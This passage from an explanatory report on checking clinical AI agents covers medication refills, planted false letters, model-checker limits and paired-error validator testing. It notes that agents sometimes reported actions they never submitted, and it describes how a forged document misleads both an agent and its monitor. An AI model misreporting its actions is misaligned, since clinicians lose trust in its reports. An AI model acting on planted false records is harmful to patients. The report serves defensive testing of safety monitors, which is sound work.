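A pharmacist might accept three false warnings for each real one, particularly for a dangerous drug. Few would keep reading carefully if there were thirty. Putting rules before the model checker, as the Charité researchers did, raises the checker's ratio of false to real warnings because the rules have already removed many of the errors it would have found. Running the rules first is still better because they take less compute and give the same result every time.

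The false-alarm rate of 2.6% is uncertain because it comes from only 5 false alarms in the 193 correct runs. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. If 1% of runs contained errors, between one in eight and half of the warnings could be real. Mohammadi makes the same point about a judge that flagged none of 100 correct runs. If 5% of runs contained errors, anywhere from 55% to all of that judge's warnings could be real, because 100 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6%.

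### When the checker reads the same letter

A model checker that reads the false letter has the same reason to believe it as the agent did. Its task is usually to decide whether the documents support the order, and the letter does support 1,000 mg. Ghafouri and Mohammadi both state a condition that explains why a better model may not help. If a judge's decision depends only on what it sees, and it sees the same thing in the faulty and the correct version, then its expected paired discrimination is zero:

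```
V(faulty) = V(correct)  ⇒  E[Δ] = 0
```

V is everything the judge can see. Both researchers apply this to judges that read only an agent's final answer, but it also applies to a perfect forgery. Suppose two patients have identical charts and identical letters reporting a dose of 1,000 mg, but a specialist wrote one letter and the other patient made theirs up. The checker receives the same text in both cases, so no model could flag the forgery more often than the genuine letter.

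Forgeries are rarely perfect, and a strong model might notice an odd phrase or a visit date that conflicts with another entry. Eminovic and colleagues tested whether a more capable checker would find more of the errors by replacing Gemma with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the six agents. The rate of high-severity errors was 18.2% with Claude and 16.1% with Gemma, a difference that could easily be chance (the interval runs from 4.3 points lower to 8.4 points higher with Claude). Claude blocked about half as many entries (135 versus 240), and a similar share of its blocks were justified. One run on two agents could have missed a modest benefit, but the result fits the researchers' view that the remaining errors looked well supported to any reader of the same documents.

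Using a checker from a different model family addresses a separate risk, that two copies of one model may miss the same errors or favour each other's work. The evidence for a benefit is weak. When Claude replaced Gemma as the checker of a Gemma agent, high-severity errors fell by 2.1 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 10.0 to a rise of 5.9. Ghafouri found no evidence that judges favoured agents from their own family once the analysis accounted for the type of error. A hospital that needs a model checker anyway may as well choose one from a different family, but a false statement in a letter could still mislead both models because both read it.

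Separating the evidence is more promising. A hospital could hide the letter from the checker and ask it whether the signed prescriptions, test results and pharmacy records support a dose of 1,000 mg. They do not, so the checker would hold the order. It would also hold the order if the letter were genuine, and someone would then have to phone the specialist's clinic. Sakib and colleagues' defence partly does this by testing a record's judgments against the patient's findings, but the letter's claim could pass as a finding. Kearns's redesigned system stopped tool misuse but not false diagnoses planted in record fields, because restricting the agent's tools does not separate the evidence.

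*Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that gives the checker better evidence. The system, CLEAR-Med, answers researchers' questions about a table of 532 newborns with brain injury. One model writes a database query, runs it and drafts an answer. Ordinary code then checks details such as units, arithmetic and whether the query covered the right patients. Finally, a model from a different company reviews the draft alongside the query and the database's actual result. It can accept the draft, return it for one repair or decline to answer, but it cannot supply a number of its own.

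The first model answered correctly 66% of the time in tests with 25 questions, each asked five times, so its answers need checking. Dehkalani and colleagues have not yet tested the second model, and the guarantee they prove covers only properties written as code. For the refill, a similar checker would query the prescription table and find 500 mg, whatever dose the letter gave. This check would fail if the false dose had been entered in the table.

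### Testing a hospital's own validator

A hospital can use paired errors to test its validator before connecting an agent to live records. For refills, the test could work like this:

1. Collect correct runs from a test copy of the record system, and have a pharmacist confirm that each order was right.
2. Copy each run and make one change, such as a different patient, a tenfold dose or a missing kidney test. Ghafouri's eight types are a good start, and the hospital's own incident reports will suggest more.
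3. Make some harmless changes too, such as putting the fields in a different order. A checker that flags these is reacting to any change at all.
4. Send every original and every copy through the validator separately. Record whether it allows, holds or rejects the call, and which check was responsible.
5. Calculate paired discrimination for each type of error, and report it beside the false-alarm rate.

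Results by type are more useful than an overall score. In Ghafouri's comparison, the rules scored 71% overall but caught no wrong codes, which a hospital could fix by adding one rule.

A hospital can test how the validator handles a wrong argument by editing the tool call. To test a false statement, it has to edit the document and run the agent again, as Eminovic and colleagues did, because the statement may also change which records the agent looks up. Agents vary from run to run, so the hospital has to run each version several times.

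*DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a simple version of this test, run on a system that writes reports on patients' diabetes risk. The researchers altered one report to say that a patient's fasting blood sugar was rising, when the structured record listed it as stable. The system flagged the claim and showed the physician both statements together, which was possible because the record held an independent version of the fact.

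If the metformin test uses a genuine letter and a false one with the same wording, a validator that holds every dose change from an unconfirmed letter will treat them alike and score zero, even though it is doing what the hospital wants. The hospital should therefore also test a pair in which a pharmacy record showing 1,000 mg supports the genuine letter. A good validator would send the genuine order to the prescriber for normal approval and hold the false one until someone had called the clinic.

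Planted errors may not occur in the same proportions as an agent's own mistakes. The hospital can run its rules over ordinary logs to find out what an agent gets wrong without interference. Ghafouri did this with 1,260 unaltered runs, and 25% broke at least one rule, most often because of a missing laboratory check, an incorrect order or an action that the agent reported but never submitted.

The test also needs many correct runs, because the false-alarm rate largely determines whether clinicians will keep reading the warnings. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.5%, a hospital would need about 740 correct runs with no false alarms. A nurse who handles 40 refills a day would get through that many in about four weeks, though a pharmacist would have to confirm that each one was correct.
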